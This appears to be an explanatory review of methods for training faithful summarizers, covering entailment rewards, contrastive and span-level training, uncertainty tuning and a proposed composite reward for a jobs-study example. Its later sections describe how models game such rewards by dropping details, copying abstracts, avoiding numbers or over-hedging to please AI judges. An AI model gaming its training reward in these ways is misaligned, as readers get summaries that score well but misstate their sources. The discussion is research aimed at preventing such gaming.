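Most attempts to train faithful summarizers have targeted unsupported statements. Researchers were using entailment scores as a training signal by 2018, according to the survey *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021). Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, applied the idea to models with up to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Their method works as follows:

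1. Train a summarizer in the usual way, on articles paired with existing summaries.
2. Have it write new summaries, and use an entailment model to estimate the probability that each one follows from its article.
3. Adjust the summarizer to make high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original version.

The reward for a summary is (1 − α) log *P* + α log(*q*/*r*), where *P* is the probability of entailment, and *q* and *r* are the probabilities that the original and current summarizers give to the summary. The second term is negative when the current summarizer gives a high probability to a summary that the original would hardly ever have written. The researchers set α to 0.1 or 0.2.

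With α at 0.1, the share of XSum summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, found 56.6% fully supported, up from 27.3%. They also found that more of the summaries covered the article's main point. This was a large improvement, but the gap between 94.7% and 56.6% shows that many summaries can earn the training reward and still fail the human raters' standard.

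The training also taught models to leave out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed during training, usually for the better. In 27 of them, the new summary had dropped a detail such as a time, place or reason. For example, "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". The smallest model wrote summaries half as long as the originals. Deleting an invented detail is right, but the reward is just as high for deleting a real one, such as the lower end of a range.

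Contrastive training instead teaches a model to tell good and bad versions of the same summary apart. Like Zhao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues made bad versions by swapping in other quantities from the article, but they also swapped names. They trained a small model to score the good version higher, using a loss that includes max(0, *bad* − *good* + *margin*). This term is zero once the good version's score exceeds the bad version's by the chosen margin. The small model chose between a finished summary and corrected versions of it, but didn't write summaries itself.

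Human experts checked 95 summaries that this method had changed. They judged 59.5% of the corrected versions faithful, compared with 23.8% of the originals. But the share of summaries that misused information from the article rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. In one case, the original summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which is true but wasn't in the article, and the correction changed it to 39.

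Other researchers have used contrastive training on the summarizer itself. In tests by Roit and colleagues, raters judged 28.3% of summaries from one such system, CLIFF, to be fully supported, compared with 38.3% of those from a small model trained on entailment. What a model learns depends on how the bad summaries differ from the good ones. A program could easily create examples to teach it about ranges by changing "4 to 14%" to "14%" or "up to 14%" and labeling the result as bad.

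### Marking the unfaithful words

An entailment reward gives one score to a whole summary, even if only three words are wrong. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, gave models more precise feedback. Four small models summarized news articles and conversations, and GPT-4o marked words inconsistent with the source. This produced 111,897 training examples, about 43% of which contained marked words.

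The researchers compared three ways of using the marks:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the normal training rule for the marked words. Normal training minimizes −log *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for a word. Gradient ascent minimizes log *p* for the marked words.
- **Unlikelihood training** minimizes −log(1 − *p*) for the marked words.
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds the changes from faithful training to the original model and subtracts the changes from unfaithful training.

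The difference between the two formulas matters because log *p* has no minimum. Reducing a word's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the gradient-ascent loss by another 4.6, but the unlikelihood loss by only 0.01. Gradient ascent therefore keeps strongly lowering the word's probability even after the word has become rare. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when the marked words had a very small weight, and why larger weights could stop a model from writing coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked when the marked words had most of the weight.

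When Llama 3.1 8B was trained only on faithful summaries of conversations, GPT-4o gave its summaries an average consistency grade of 4.58 out of 5. The average was 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. GPT-4o also labeled the training data, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. A separate automatic score also improved, but no people checked the summaries.

This approach could teach a model not to change "may displace" to "will displace" if GPT-4o marked the change, but it can't teach the model to keep the lower end of a range, because a missing number leaves no words to mark. A summary with no marked words also counts as a good example, so the model would be trained to imitate "Fast adoption may displace up to 14% of jobs", even though it omits the lower end.

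### Teaching a model to express its own uncertainty

Two newer methods train models to use hedges properly, but the hedges express the model's uncertainty about its own answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. It creates training examples in five steps:

1. The model answers a question several times.
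2. A program splits each answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, the program calculates the share of the other answers that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence in the claim.
4. The program chooses a matching phrase, such as "likely" for a confidence of 55 to 70% or "certain" for anything above 90%.
5. Another language model works the phrase into the answer.

The original model then trains on these hedged answers so that it can hedge appropriately without answering each question many times. Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 trivia questions with ten answers each, and skipped the second step because nearly all the answers contained only one claim.

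One study scored how well a model's hedges matched its confidence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Three small models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training and 0.71 to 0.79 afterwards. Asking the models to hedge, without training them, raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. The share of correct answers fell by up to 3.6 percentage points in tests of one model. The hedged answers can sound odd, as in "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", but they warn the user that the model is mostly guessing.

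Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models with rewards instead of ready-made examples. Metacognition means a model's ability to judge its own performance. The model writes several answers to each question and attaches a confidence score to every sentence. The largest part of the reward depends on how closely these scores match the consistency of the model's answers. Smaller parts depend on accuracy, how well confidence predicts correctness, and format. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

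The model also predicts what share of its sentences have well-matched confidence scores. If *F* is the true share and *G* is the predicted share, the method calculates *Z* = 1 − (*G* − *F*)². When an answer has an above-average match, the method multiplies its advantage over the average on that part of the reward by 1 + *Z*. Suppose 80% of such an answer's sentences have well-matched scores. If the model predicted 80%, the advantage doubles. If it predicted 30%, *Z* is 0.75 and the multiplier is 1.75, so even a poor prediction lowers the multiplier only slightly.

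In a separate stage, another model turns the scores into hedges. This lets developers change the style of hedging without repeating the training.

Training used only 2,000 trivia questions, split evenly between those where the model had rated its own hedging highest and those where it had rated it lowest. On a revised version of the earlier measure, averaged over ten datasets, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. Training with the same rewards but without the multiplier gave 0.77 for Llama and 0.51 for Qwen, so the multiplier mattered much more for Qwen. Both small models scored well above GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which had received special prompts but no extra training.

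These methods could make summaries less faithful. Suppose a model writes ten summaries of the invented jobs study, and every one contains "fast adoption will displace 14% of jobs". Because the summaries agree, both methods would treat the claim as certain and not flag the word "will". If a trial report states firmly that a drug lowered blood pressure, but the model's drafts disagree about whether it did, the methods would call for a hedge that isn't in the report.

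The same techniques might work if training matched a summary's certainty to that of its source instead of to the consistency of the model's answers. Belem and colleagues suggest, as future work, training on rewrites that preserve certainty or penalizing rewrites that change it. No preprint seems to describe training a summarizer to preserve its source's certainty or to avoid broadening its conclusions. It is less clear whether anyone has trained a model to keep ranges or scenario conditions, but none of the methods described here does so.

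### A possible reward for the jobs study

The following reward is an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It combines three measures:

- **Support (*S*)** is 1 if the summary follows from the study and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Coverage (*C*)** is the share of three requirements that the summary meets. It must give both ends of any range it mentions, state how the result depends on the speed of adoption, and mention both jobs lost and jobs added.
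- **Certainty shift (*d*)** runs from −2 (clearly less certain than the study) to +2 (clearly more certain), the scale that Belem and colleagues used.

The reward is *R* = *S* + *C* − 0.25|*d*|. It uses the absolute value of the shift, *d*, so adding doubt lowers the reward as much as adding the same amount of certainty. In the table, each summary begins "In the country studied, over ten years".

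| Summary | *S* | *C* | *d* | *S* + *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast adoption may displace 4 to 14% of jobs, while new tasks may add 3 to 9%. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Jobs lost may outnumber jobs added or the reverse, and the estimated losses are larger if adoption is fast. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fast adoption could perhaps displace something like 4 to 14% of jobs, while new tasks could perhaps add something like 3 to 9%. | 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
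| Fast adoption may displace up to 14% of jobs. | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Fast adoption will displace 4 to 14% of jobs, while new tasks will add 3 to 9%. | 0 | 1 | +2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The technology will eliminate 14% of jobs. | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −0.5 |

If summaries are scored on support alone, the top four tie, so training would not teach a model to choose the complete version over "up to 14%". Adding coverage separates them, but coverage gives a full score to the summary that hedges everything. That summary ranks below the plain ones only when the certainty penalty is added.

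The weights are a matter of judgment. Doubling the certainty penalty would lower the over-hedged summary's score to 1, below that of the summary that says "up to 14%". That seems wrong, because a reader can ignore a few extra hedges but can't recover the range or the jobs added if the summary omits them.

Even with these weights, training might at first encourage "up to 14%". If a model wrote all six summaries for comparison, their average reward would be about 1.14, and "up to 14%" would score above that. Once the model stopped writing the two unsupported summaries, the average would rise to about 1.71, and training would start to discourage "up to 14%".

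### How a model could game the reward

A model could game this reward by raising its score without writing better summaries. The easiest way would be to copy the study's abstract, which would probably score close to 2. A length limit would prevent that. A model could also learn to avoid numbers, since a summary without ranges can't report only one end of a range. The version without numbers is fair to this study, but a model that never reported numbers would be little use to someone who needs to know how many jobs are at risk. A small bonus for complete ranges would help.

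The certainty measure has a similar weakness if it gives one verdict for the whole summary. A model could overstate the job losses and understate the gains, and the two shifts might cancel out, so the judge would have to compare each claim separately. The support measure also has to catch swapped numbers, which the coverage measure can't detect.

Models also tend to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training. LLM judges often overlook omissions unless they have a list of what to look for, so before training, someone would need to go through each source and list what its summary must include. The list must also suit the study, because a model required to mention an opposing estimate in every summary might overemphasize a trivial result, or invent one, when the study found nothing important to set against its main finding.

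A model can game a judge by hedging. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, penalizes excess hedging. A caption may contain one hedge per 90 words without penalty, and each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%.

Penalizing hedges makes sense for images, but a summary should contain about as much doubt as its source. The X-ray sentences in the study by Belem and colleagues had 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words. If the penalty counted those markers, a faithful 90-word summary would lose about 28% of its reward. The certainty shift avoids this problem because it compares the summary with the source instead of counting hedges.

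Using an AI judge's general opinion of quality could make excess hedging worse. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash review paragraphs that a model had either only polished or revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs scored 1.22 points higher overall (out of 10) when the request mentioned those concerns. When another model then removed only the unsupported qualifications from paragraphs by four models, the average score fell by 0.82 points. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of other content, since scores fell further when more words were removed.

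By contrast, four PhD students found GPT-6 Astra's more defensive versions harder to read than the polished ones, rating them 5.05 out of 7 for ease compared with 5.75. They also thought the authors sounded less certain, although they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. Four readers are too few to generalize from, but Liao and colleagues reasonably warn against using AI review scores to train models without checking the added qualifications against the evidence.

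The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested penalized doubt, whereas these AI reviewers rewarded it. Training on the reward model's scores could make a summary more certain than its source, and training on the reviewers' scores could make it less certain. Developers who tried the reward for the jobs study would therefore need to test the trained model with people, or at least with a judge not used in training, and count added doubt separately from added certainty.
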